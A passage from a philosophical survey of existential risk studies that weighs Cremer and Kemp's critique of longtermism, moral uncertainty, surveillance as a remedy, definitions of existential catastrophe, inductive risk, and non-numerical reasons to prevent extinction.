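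1. The field's most influential framework combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.
2. Few people hold this combination of views.
3. Researchers' values affect what they count as a risk and which remedies they recommend.
4. The remedies could affect everyone, and governments have begun to listen to the researchers.
5. When a decision affects everyone and its moral and factual basis is uncertain, it is undemocratic and dangerous to rely on the values of a small, powerful minority.

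They conclude that the field should bring in people with a wider range of values and submit its recommendations to ordinary citizens. They also want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp support the first premise by citing the popularity of Bostrom's work. By May 2021 his papers of 2002 and 2013 together had 1,046 citations, while the alternative framework by Liu, Lauta and Maas had 24. These counts don't measure how many people accept Bostrom's morality, since critics cite him too. Some of Cremer and Kemp's reviewers told them that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it wasn't dominant if it did. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", meaning that a text can belong to it without containing every element. That is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the premise hard to test. A researcher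 who wants to prevent pandemics and has never thought about posthumans can fairly say that the description doesn't fit her.

There is better evidence for a weaker version of the premise. Beard and Torres judged that perhaps a significant majority of the field's scholars were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Scholars can hold such convictions without being transhumanists or total utilitarians. After a May 2023 workshop co-hosted by Cremer's and Kemp's institutes, a group of the field's own researchers issued the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which said that the field needed a diversity of methods and perspectives and had not yet achieved it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has also said that it supports a pluralistic field.

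### How unusual are these values?

Cremer and Kemp support their second premise with the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories in which only outcomes make acts right or wrong. They reason that utilitarians must be fewer, and total utilitarians fewer still. PhilPapers has since published newer figures.

| Theory | Accept or lean toward it, 2020 | Endorse only this theory, 2020 |
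|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology (some duties hold whatever the outcome) | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

The consequentialists' share did not necessarily rise between the two surveys. PhilPapers warns against comparing the later survey's results with those of 2009, because it covered a different population and used different parameters. Consequentialists are a minority of philosophers in both surveys, but so is every other group, so a field that relied wholly on deontology would be about as unrepresentative. The figures are therefore a reason not to rely on any single theory, rather than evidence that consequentialism is eccentric.

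The share of philosophers who are consequentialists is also a poor measure of support for longtermism. Someone can accept that most of what is at stake lies in the far future without being a consequentialist, and weak longtermism requires even less. Philosophers' views also don't show what the public thinks.

In the same survey, philosophers had mixed attitudes to the transhumanist part of the combination. Only 13% would enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences, while 77% would refuse. If a person's brain is replaced by a digital copy, 54% think the person dies and 27% think the person survives. These answers suggest little enthusiasm for a future of simulated pleasure, although someone who thinks uploading would kill her could still believe that digital minds have good lives. But 64% consider human genetic engineering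 permissible, and slightly more philosophers would choose immortality (45%) than would decline it (41%).

Cremer and Kemp's own evidence about transhumanism is thinner. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, with a median age in the early thirties. The survey describes only the association's members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas. Their more persuasive example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but never makes another major technological advance. Under Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year, though few people would group the two together.

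### From values to power

Cremer and Kemp use Ord's treatment of artificial intelligence to show that values shape recommendations. Ord considers it the largest source of existential risk this century, but he recommends research on making advanced systems safe instead of trying to delay or stop their development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that he either assumes technology can't be stopped or wants it for the sake of the future it could bring. The example is weaker than they suggest, because someone with quite different values might also expect a ban to fail. It shows that the recommendation depends on a disputable assumption, but not that the assumption is a moral one.

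Critics have more evidence that the field is concentrated and influential. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, which a Facebook co-founder and his wife created, had given $196 million to projects on potential risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. The UN Secretary-General has used the field's ideas in a report on the UN's direction, and a think tank in London passes its researchers' advice to the British government.

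Dependence on a few donors can also discourage criticism. Cremer and Kemp said some senior scholars tried to stop them from publishing, mostly for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. MacAskill replied publicly that he would be glad to fund critical work, and people at Open Philanthropy and another funder, EA Funds, gave similar assurances. These replies are some evidence that the funders would not have retaliated, but a young researcher who depends on one or two funders may stay quiet anyway.

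### Can a minority reasonably dominate a field?

One reply to these objections is that unpopular moral views can be true. Most people in many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery, and the few who objected were right. Cremer and Kemp grant the point, saying that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". But the reply does little to weaken the legitimacy objection, because even a minority that is right, as the abolitionists were, still has to persuade others.

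Longtermists can also reply to the charge of being undemocratic by arguing that it is undemocratic to consult only present citizens. Future people can't vote, so a democracy that consults only its present citizens ignores almost everyone its decisions about extinction might affect. The strength of this reply depends on whether people who might never exist have a claim to representation, which is part of what longtermists and their critics disagree about.

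A more interesting defence is that longtermists are over-represented but this harms no one. Suppose they make up a tenth of the population, and ten research fields have ten senior posts each. If every field mirrored the population, longtermists would hold one post in each. They care much more about existential risk than about the other nine subjects, so they would swap their nine posts elsewhere for the nine they lack in existential risk. Everyone else would gain full control of the other nine fields by leaving one they cared little about. Longtermists would then hold every post in existential risk research but still only a tenth of all posts, and each group would be better off by its own standards.

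This is a good argument against the idea that every research field must be representative of humanity. Nobody demands that people who study medieval manuscripts have typical views about their importance. But the argument has two limits. First, nobody agreed to such an exchange, and longtermists have gained much of their influence in the field because a few very rich people share their views, not because they gave up influence elsewhere. Second, the exchange benefits both groups only if other people don't mind much what the field decides. They may not mind much whether a grant goes to research on volcanic winters or solar storms, but they will mind if the field recommends that governments put the whole population under surveillance.

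A defender can answer that researchers don't make policy, and that many other groups will have their say before a democracy adopts such a measure, so longtermists won't dominate the decision as they dominate a small academic field. This is a fair answer in ordinary democratic politics, but it is less reassuring when the advice goes privately to a few officials or comes during an emergency. Specialisation therefore justifies letting longtermists choose much of the field's research, but not treating their recommendations as if the rest of the population had already agreed to them.

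### Hedging between moral theories

According to the error objection, a longtermist should allow for the possibility that she is wrong. One method philosophers have developed for this is to choose the option with the highest expected moral value. To calculate an option's expected moral value, she multiplies how good it is according to each moral theory by the probability that the theory is true, then adds up the results.

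Suppose a philanthropist with $100 billion faces the earlier choice between bednets and the programme that cuts extinction risk by one in a thousand. She is 99% confident that only living people count, in which case the bednets save about three times as many lives. Her remaining 1% of confidence is in total utilitarianism, which also counts the programme's 10 trillion future lives. Weighted at 1%, those still amount to 100 billion lives, so under the method she should fund the programme. The result would change only if her confidence in total utilitarianism fell below about one in 600,000.

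She wanted to avoid relying on a single theory, but under this method a theory she thinks is almost certainly false determines her decision. Cremer and Kemp note that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh other views once the calculation includes large future populations. They also doubt whether we can compare moral theories in this way. The calculation treats a life saved on one theory as worth the same as a life saved on the other, but neither theory provides a way to convert its units into the other's. If we instead treat the difference between the two options as equally important on each theory, the calculation favors the bednets by 99 to 1.

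The philanthropist could also divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, giving $99 billion to bednets and $1 billion to the programme. No single theory would then decide where all the money goes, but she may have misspent part of it by the standards of whichever theory is true. None of these methods is clearly right, so a longtermist can reasonably say that she has taken moral uncertainty into account and remains a longtermist, though critics can just as reasonably object that she chose a method that favours theories with large numbers in them.

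Cremer and Kemp prefer to reduce error by involving more people. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a group of individually better ones, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues on similar grounds that inclusive democracies make better decisions in the long run. This work supports bringing volcanologists, historians and disaster planners into the field, because they can help one another work out how a catastrophe would spread. It helps less with moral disagreement, because a group can be more or less accurate only if there is a correct answer, and people who disagree about whether it is a loss if possible future people never exist have no agreed way to tell who is closer to it.

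### When the remedy is the danger

Some responses to a catastrophic risk could themselves do great harm. Cremer and Kemp call this danger "response risk", a term from climate science, and argue that the techno-utopian approach makes it especially high.

Their main example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom considered that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default, for instance by letting almost anyone build a weapon of mass destruction from easily available materials. He described a combination of worldwide surveillance, preventive policing and effective global governance as a protection against this. Everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could watch for dangerous activity and send drones or police to stop it.

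Cremer and Kemp fear that such a system would produce the permanent dictatorship that existential risk researchers themselves want to avoid. They also object to how Bostrom treats the obvious alternative of giving up the dangerous technology, which he considered both unrealistic and a catastrophe in its own right. They think his values create the problem, because if halting technological progress is itself an existential catastrophe, people must choose between living with terrible weapons and living under total surveillance. They reply that states have given up dangerous technology before, and cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research.

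Bostrom's recommendation was conditional. He wrote in the 2019 paper that if such inventions were possible, dealing with them would require worldwide surveillance, in some scenarios even before the invention existed. His argument also does not depend on longtermism. If any angry person could destroy a city, people who cared only about their own children might demand the same surveillance. Cremer and Kemp's historical examples confirm this. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and during the Cold War it gave the president alone the power to start a nuclear war. Americans accepted both because they were afraid for themselves and their country.

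Longtermism can greatly increase the harm that seems justified to reduce extinction risk. Imagine a measure that would certainly kill a billion people but make extinction less likely. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it saves more lives than it takes only if it lowers the risk by more than 12.5 percentage points. If 10<sup>16</sup> future people count equally, a reduction of just over 0.00001 percentage points is enough. Émile Torres, who wrote the history of the field with Beard, has pressed this point especially strongly. Crary, crediting Torres, argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that preventing extinction appears so important on this view that it would justify almost any means, including steps that led to millions of deaths. The objection is about what the reasoning implies, and Crary adds that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures.

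Longtermists can reply by accepting absolute or very strong prohibitions on killing, as Greaves and MacAskill allow when they limit their argument about duty to acts that violate no serious moral constraint. They can also reply that permanent tyranny would forfeit the future just as extinction would. If a surveillance system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a tyranny as bad as extinction, it must lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worth having. A careful longtermist therefore has an exceptionally strong reason to worry about response risk. But nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably, and a leader who already wants the system will choose figures that favour it.

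Cremer and Kemp would therefore require the consent of ordinary citizens, who would have to live with the remedy. They observe that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. A popular vote is an imperfect safeguard, since an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act. But it would at least prevent a few people from deciding alone that everyone else should bear a large and certain harm for a small and speculative benefit.

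### Donors and institutions

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, argues more broadly that longtermists don't examine the economic and political causes of catastrophe, and that this is partly why rich donors like them. In their books, Ord and MacAskill recommend cleaner energy, agreements to cut emissions and other climate measures that fit within the existing economic system. According to Crary, neither seriously considers that the system might have to change. She also thinks their interest in extinction makes them treat climate change as less urgent, because some people would probably survive it. Yet it is already killing and displacing many people, she says, especially in racialised and Indigenous groups.

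In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach describe how donors' interests might distort the field. They imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might eventually wipe out humanity. To keep governments from regulating it, the billionaire pays for research on the distant danger, and the public assumes that somebody is dealing with the problem. Kaspersen and Wallach believe this is happening with AI, and note that some of the same billionaires fund both AI development and institutes that study its existential risks. They don't accuse philosophers such as MacAskill of bad faith. The overlap in funding is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish the motive they suggest, since someone who sincerely feared the technology might also fund research on its dangers. They also quote Torres as saying that critics might accuse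 longtermists of diverting attention from actual people to digital people in the far future. How far this criticism applies depends on the project, since a better vaccine, for example, would protect people alive today as well as future generations.

Crary criticises longtermists partly for what they have done and partly for what she thinks they are unable to do. She supports the first criticism with specific evidence from their books, although she mentions MacAskill's calls for systemic change and dismisses them as empty rhetoric. The second criticism responds to some effective altruists who say that nothing prevents them from supporting political movements if those do the most good. Crary answers that they can't recognise structural injustice at all, because they judge everything from a detached, universal standpoint and leave out the history that explains who is oppressed and how. This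 seems too strong. A longtermist can read that history, and if she learns that arms manufacturers or unaccountable technology companies make catastrophe more likely, she has a reason to want to reform them.

If Crary is right, giving up longtermism would not be enough. She rejects Peter Singer's proposal that effective altruists return to helping people who are poor now, because it keeps the same detached method and indifference to institutions. Her objection would also apply to a pandemic prevention programme that never mentioned future generations, if it took money from the same foundations and left the same companies alone.

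## Separating the study of catastrophe from the ethics of catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp want to change the field's method as well as its membership. They think researchers can study how catastrophes happen without first agreeing on why they would be bad. To make this easier, Cremer and Kemp divide the subject into four fields:

- **Extinction ethics** studies how good or bad human extinction would be on different moral views.
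- **Existential ethics** studies which forms of society are good or bad, both in the far future and now. It includes deciding which futures would be dystopias.
- **Catastrophic risks** covers the causes of global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- **Extinction risks** covers whatever could make humanity die out, including catastrophes that would not kill everyone by themselves.

Cremer and Kemp consider catastrophic risks and extinction risks open to scientific risk analysis. They see the two branches of ethics as mainly philosophical, though they allow that each of the four topics has some factual and some theoretical parts.

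Research on natural extinction risk already works roughly like this. *Homo sapiens* has survived for some 200,000 years, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record to argue that natural hazards have less than a one in 14,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. Cremer and Kemp caution that such figures assume people today are exactly as vulnerable as people in the Palaeolithic. Ord's hopes for the future have no bearing on this disagreement, and someone who thought extinction would be good could still help to settle it.

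### The trouble with "potential"

The usual definitions of existential risk make this separation difficult. Bostrom's definition refers to "desirable future development" and Ord's to humanity's potential. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord have proposed a third, based on the loss of a large fraction of expected value. To decide whether an event meets any of these definitions, a researcher needs some view about which futures are worth having.

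Ord deliberately leaves humanity's potential unspecified. He proposes that we first reduce existential risk to a very low level ("existential security"), then take as long as we need to decide together what kind of future to aim for (the "Long Reflection"). Cremer and Kemp object that we have to know what our potential is before we can identify threats to it. Suppose a government could make engineered pandemics almost impossible by permanently closing every laboratory able to alter a virus. Someone who hopes that biotechnology will one day abolish ageing may think this would destroy much of humanity's potential, while someone who wants people to live more simply may think it would destroy none. The government would need to settle this disagreement before deciding whether to close the laboratories, but Ord's plan leaves such questions until after humanity has reached existential security.

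A defender of Ord can reply that we don't need a full account of the good future to know that some events would ruin almost every version of it. A student who hasn't chosen a career can still know that she should finish school. Cremer and Kemp accept part of this reply. Hardly anyone wants to live through a nuclear winter, they say, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good options. But Ord also wants to prevent dystopias, so he has to decide in advance which societies are dystopian. One of his examples is a society whose ideology leads it to renounce further technological progress, which some people would consider reasonable. So we can't postpone every question about value, although we may be able to postpone many.

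Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions give no threshold. How much potential must an event destroy, and how sure must we be that the loss is permanent? Greaves makes the definition more exact by comparing an event with the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The event is an existential catastrophe if

(expected value lost through the event) ÷ (expected value lost through immediate extinction) > α,

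where α is some large fraction. She suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable, and she doesn't mind the vagueness, because the concept itself is vague. Yet the choice can change the result. Suppose a pandemic destroys civilisation and leaves a 40% chance of full recovery, and suppose that a future without recovery would be worth almost nothing. The pandemic then destroys about 60% of the future's expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Two teams could agree about all the facts and about the value of every possible future, and still publish different estimates of existential risk.

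Greaves argues that Ord's word "potential" comes to the same thing as "value", though it sounds more neutral. If humanity's potential were the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave that potential intact. To count the dictatorship as a catastrophe, we have to weigh how good each possible future would be by how probable it is, which means calculating expected value. Greaves doesn't regard this as a fault, since people discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad.

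Cremer and Kemp think, however, that neutral wording can hide a researcher's values from readers and even from the researcher. They prefer Bostrom's definition in this respect because its commitment to advanced technology is explicit, so readers can reject it. They think Ord has a similar commitment but states it less openly. For instance, he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why people who don't farm would have lost their potential, and he devotes much of his last chapter to settling space. The agriculture example is weaker evidence than they suggest. A world without farming could support far fewer people and probably no hospitals or universities, so many readers with no interest in space would also see a permanent return to it as a terrible loss.

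### A billion good years and a one-in-six chance

A definition of catastrophe based on value can differ greatly from what most people mean by the word, as Bostrom's typology shows. It has four categories: extinction before humanity reaches "technological maturity", failure to reach maturity, reaching it in an irredeemably flawed form, and ruin afterwards. Technological maturity means the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp's example of a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without a major technological advance would belong in the second category because its technology has reached a plateau.

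At 100 million births a year, 10<sup>17</sup> people would live in that society, ten times Matheny's low estimate of the number who might yet live on Earth. Losing even a much smaller future would make extinction look overwhelmingly bad to a total utilitarian, yet Bostrom's typology counts this society as a failure. He need not think it as bad as extinction next year, because events in the same category can differ in how bad they are. But any total for "existential risk" under his definition includes both the probability of this society and the probability that everyone dies.

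Readers of the literature disagree about such cases. In the online comments on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper on definitions, one reader says that we normally want to count a permanent halt to progress as an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people go on living good lives. But the journalist Tom Chivers, in his *Spectator* review of *The Precipice*, mentions living in harmony with the Earth for a billion years as one of the futures we can look forward to if we survive. The comments on the paper also include the complaint that defining the concept by expected value "just transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'".

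Chivers's review also shows how a broad definition can mislead the public. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but Chivers describes it as the chance that we won't survive. Cremer and Kemp say the media repeatedly make this mistake, citing a *New Yorker* article as an example. *how close is humanity to edge* (2020), a blog post that reproduces part of the article, says Ord gives artificial intelligence a one-in-ten chance of "ending humanity". Raines (2020), in *How to avoid extinction*, likewise presents the whole book as an answer to how to avoid human extinction.

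Suppose that only half of Ord's one in six came from extinction, and the rest from dystopias and collapses that left many people alive. A newspaper that gave the chance of extinction as one in six would then have doubled the true figure of one in twelve. Careful reporting would correct the mistake, but a reader who cared only about extinction would still need a separate figure for it. A combined estimate is of little use to anyone who doesn't share its author's view of which outcomes belong together.

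### Sorting the questions about an engineered pandemic

Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports that Ord considers a bioengineered pandemic one of the two most likely causes of human extinction, along with AI that escapes human control. Suppose someone releases an engineered virus that kills 99.9% of humanity and leaves 8 million people scattered around the world. Many of the questions this raises fit into Cremer and Kemp's four fields.

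| Question | Field |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that an engineered virus will kill at least 10% of humanity this century? | Catastrophic risks |
| Would food and electricity supplies hold out if half the workforce were ill or afraid to leave home? | Catastrophic risks |
| Could the virus reach every remote island and polar research station? | Extinction risks |
| Could 8 million scattered survivors find one another, grow food and raise children? | Extinction risks |
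| How much worse would it be to kill everyone than to kill 99.9%? | Extinction ethics |
| If the survivors' descendants farmed contentedly for a million years but never rebuilt cities, would that be a tragedy? | Existential ethics |
| May a government put every biologist under surveillance to prevent the release? | Existential ethics |

Cremer and Kemp intend the division to discourage the question "Is this an existential risk?", which they call naive. They think it leads researchers to add up the deaths a hazard would cause directly and dismiss the hazard if it would not kill everyone. They prefer to ask how much an event raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world when it happens. Eight million survivors might be enough to continue the species in normal times but not during a volcanic winter. A pandemic that killed only 1% of humanity would also matter to the study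 of extinction if it made nuclear war more likely.

Some important questions don't fit neatly into any of the four fields. One is how likely it is that the survivors would never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Another is how likely it is that, if governments took emergency powers during the pandemic, one of them would end up ruling the world permanently. Both questions are factual, but neither is about extinction, and a lasting dictatorship need not involve mass death. We can use existential ethics to judge whether such a regime would be a dystopia, but we still have to estimate how likely it is.

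Greaves suggests that researchers could fill this gap by using their ideas about value to choose which outcomes to investigate, and then studying each outcome in less evaluative terms. For example, a political scientist might estimate the chance that one government will rule the whole world for a thousand years. She would not need to decide whether such a government would destroy humanity's potential, and people who disagreed about that could all use her estimate.

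Policy decisions will still need several of the fields at once. Whether to ban experiments that make viruses more contagious depends on how dangerous the experiments are, how much they help vaccine research, how bad a pandemic would be and how much freedom scientists should have. Cremer and Kemp accept that some debate about existential ethics is necessary to ensure that measures against a risk are proportionate and not dangerous in themselves.

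### How much evidence is enough

Separating the study of risk from ethics resembles an older ideal in the philosophy of science, that science should be value-free. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, explains that the ideal allows moral and political values to influence a scientist's choice of topic but not her assessment of the evidence. For example, an epidemiologist may study pandemics because she is afraid for her children, but she shouldn't treat her fear as evidence that a pandemic is likely.

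*Inductive Risk* calls the argument from inductive risk one of the strongest objections to this ideal. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a classic statement of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves the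 question in that form.

Heather Douglas has since developed the argument. In a passage quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), she compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free so as not to convict the innocent. Price applies the same reasoning to existential risk, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew of seven, and Price thinks we should be far stricter when 8 billion lives are at stake. As a crude upper limit for technology that threatens the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. It isn't obvious how to compare the risk of a single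 flight with the risk of a whole technology, but his main point doesn't depend on the exact figure.

This creates a problem for the four-field division, because the seriousness of a mistake about extinction depends partly on extinction ethics. Suppose a scientific panel has to decide whether to declare a new kind of virus research safe. Precautions would remove a small risk of extinction but would also delay new medicines, at a cost of 800,000 lives. The precautions are worth taking if

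(probability of extinction) × (lives lost through extinction) > 800,000.

If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the panel can call the research safe once the probability of extinction falls below one in 10,000. If 10<sup>16</sup> future people count equally, the probability must be below about one in 12 billion. Research with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction is therefore safe by the first standard and extremely dangerous by the second, even though the evidence is the same.

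The panel could avoid the problem by reporting a probability of one in a million and letting other people decide whether that is safe. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher of science, argued that assigning probabilities is all a scientist has to do. Rudner had already considered this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so she has still had to judge whether her evidence is good enough. Many philosophers find this answer unconvincing, because a person can be 70% confident of rain without accepting any hypothesis about her confidence. Isaac Levi made a related objection to Rudner, distinguishing deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. He held that only decisions about action require us to consider how bad a mistake would be.

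Jeffrey's reply works better for some risks than for others. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact by counting asteroids and craters, but there is no comparable record of extinctions caused by engineered viruses. To arrive at one in a million, the panel must choose a model, decide which experts to trust, and judge whether to include dangers that nobody fully understands. These choices could easily change the result by a factor of a hundred. A member who most fears missing a real danger may make them differently from one who most fears obstructing useful medicine. The panel can publish a range and explain which choices lead to the high and low ends. That would reduce the influence of the members' values and make it easier to detect, but the members would still have to decide which models were plausible enough to include.

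### Deaths as a measure of catastrophe

Values also affect what researchers choose to measure. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites an international standard that defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and people can disagree about objectives. Researchers who want to avoid talking about potential often count deaths instead. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* acknowledges that this makes preserving human life a primary value, and defends the practice by arguing that people share this value more widely and hold it more strongly than most others. That is a good reason to count deaths, especially for anyone who agrees with Cremer and Kemp about representation, but it still depends on a choice about whose values to use.

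The same paper discusses a proposed "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk, but whether a risk of that size is acceptable is an ethical question. It means eight expected deaths a year if we count only the 8 billion people now alive, and 10 million a year if we also count 10<sup>16</sup> future people. Even someone who counts only the living may object that nobody chose the risk from asteroids, whereas the people who create an artificial risk usually benefit from it while endangering everyone else.

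Defining catastrophe by the number of deaths also excludes some of the worst possible futures, such as a permanent world dictatorship that killed nobody prematurely. Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction for a similar reason.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might help scientists discuss the subject in fields that avoid openly evaluative language. Greaves sees no clear advantage either way. Under a descriptive definition, people with different values could agree about which events were existential catastrophes but would disagree about how bad they were. Under an evaluative one, they could agree that existential catastrophes were terrible but would disagree about which events qualified. Whoever writes a descriptive definition must also use their own values to decide which events are important enough to describe.

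Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis "will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden". They ask researchers to define their terms precisely, state their assumptions, and keep ethics separate where they can. They also want the field to distinguish risks that are threatening under a wide range of moral views from those that are threatening only under a particular idea of humanity's potential. This proposal is weaker than removing values from research entirely, and it is compatible with the argument from inductive risk. Rudner concluded that scientists become more objective partly by being precise about the value judgments they make, and warned that those who ignore these judgments will make them haphazardly.

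A report that followed the weaker proposal might estimate a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century, a 0.2% chance that one will cause a collapse lasting thousands of years, and a 0.05% chance that one will cause extinction. Kuhlemann, who thinks mass death is nearly as bad as extinction, could base her priorities mainly on the 2%. Bostrom would be more interested in the two smaller figures. If the report gave only a combined "existential risk" of 0.25%, Kuhlemann could not work out the 2% from it.

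### What researchers and funders do

Some researchers still define their subject by humanity's potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts Ord's definition and notes that it covers technological or social stagnation as well as extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also follows Ord and includes any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

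*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to what Cremer and Kemp want. It separates how likely an event is from how bad it would be, using the formula

E[*L*] = P(*E*) × E[*L* | *E*].

The expected loss from an event *E* is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. The paper warns that this formula does not assign an agreed value to humanity's future, and that putting a number on existential loss requires explicit choices about values. It also says that estimates of extinction risk are informative only when they specify the outcome, period and assumptions. It still treats concern for humanity's future potential as central to the literature. These are only three papers, all about AI, so they can't show which practice is more common.

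People can also dislike the field's vocabulary without wanting to separate risk from ethics. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, criticises existing terms, including "global catastrophe", as biased and ambiguous. But Arepo wants to measure how much value we should expect to lose through catastrophes short of extinction, and proposes replacement terms meant to encourage more thinking about expected value. Measuring that loss requires combining the probability of a collapse with a judgment about how bad it would be.

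Classifications such as the one by Avin and colleagues don't depend on any idea of humanity's potential, but Cremer and Kemp point out that these classifications don't offer a new definition of existential risk. A researcher could use Avin's scheme to describe how a food system fails and still use Bostrom's definition to decide whether the failure matters.

Funders can likewise divide their grants by hazard while choosing among hazards for longtermist reasons. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy's database had separate categories for potential risks from AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and global catastrophic risks, the last of which had received over $37 million. A vaccine researcher could apply for a biosecurity grant without any opinion about the far future. But the categories do not explain why Open Philanthropy had given about twice as much to AI as to biosecurity. Cremer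 and Kemp observe that Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, had written a series of essays that strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach.

Policy advice can be put in new vocabulary and still rest on the same assumptions. In 2021 Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther wrote *Future Proof*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its subtitle refers to "extreme risks", a phrase that implies nothing about humanity's potential. Yet Cremer and Kemp say that the report echoed Ord's advice on AI in *The Precipice*. To meet their standard, a report that favoured safety research over delaying AI would also have to state whether it assumed that nobody could stop AI or that nobody should.

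## Moral reasons to prevent extinction that do not rest on future numbers

Even if scientists put the chance of extinction by pandemic this century at 0.05%, we would still have to decide how bad extinction would be. Total utilitarians answer mainly by counting the people who would never live. Several philosophers have looked for other reasons why it would be bad. Some deny that creating happy people improves the world at all, while others think it does but that extinction would involve other losses too.

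### Ord's five grounds

In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord gives five grounds for protecting humanity. A catastrophe would do terrible harm to the people alive at the time. It would cut off a future that could be vast. It would betray the roughly 10,000 past generations who built up what we have and handed it on. Failing to guard against it would show a lack of "civilisational virtues" such as prudence and patience, which Ord attributes to humanity as a whole much as we attribute them to a person. And we may be the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case our extinction would matter on a cosmic scale.

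Only the argument from the future depends on large populations. A sudden extinction would kill eight billion people whether or not anyone would have been born after them. The debt to the past requires successors, but ten million people in each generation might look after the inheritance as well as ten billion. Prudence doesn't depend on numbers either, since a family that stores petrol beside the stove is reckless however many grandchildren it expects. The argument from patience is less clear, because we can only blame a generation for putting itself before its descendants if it owes them something.

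Humanity's cosmic significance depends on how rare we are. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* quotes Ord, who says that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, so if we fail, the capacity to push towards what is just will vanish from the world. A small population of moral agents could preserve that capacity. But this reason to prevent extinction is weaker if moral agents exist elsewhere, and nobody knows whether they do.

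Ord is inclined to call people longtermists even if their only reason to prevent extinction is that it would break the chain of generations. That reason doesn't get stronger when the estimate of the future population rises from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>.

### What the living would lose

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. He asks us to imagine that everyone has become infertile, so that no one else will be born, though no one alive will die early. Scheffler expects that much of what we do would then seem pointless. A biologist might see little reason to work on a cancer treatment that is 50 years away, and a novelist might wonder who would read her.

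His argument is roughly that valuing something includes wanting it to last, and that many of our projects make sense only as part of something that will continue after we die. What we value now therefore gives us reason to want successors, even if we have no duty to create them. As Knutzen explains in *Unfinished Business* (2023), on this account we are attached to a way of life with its own culture and history, not just to a biological species.

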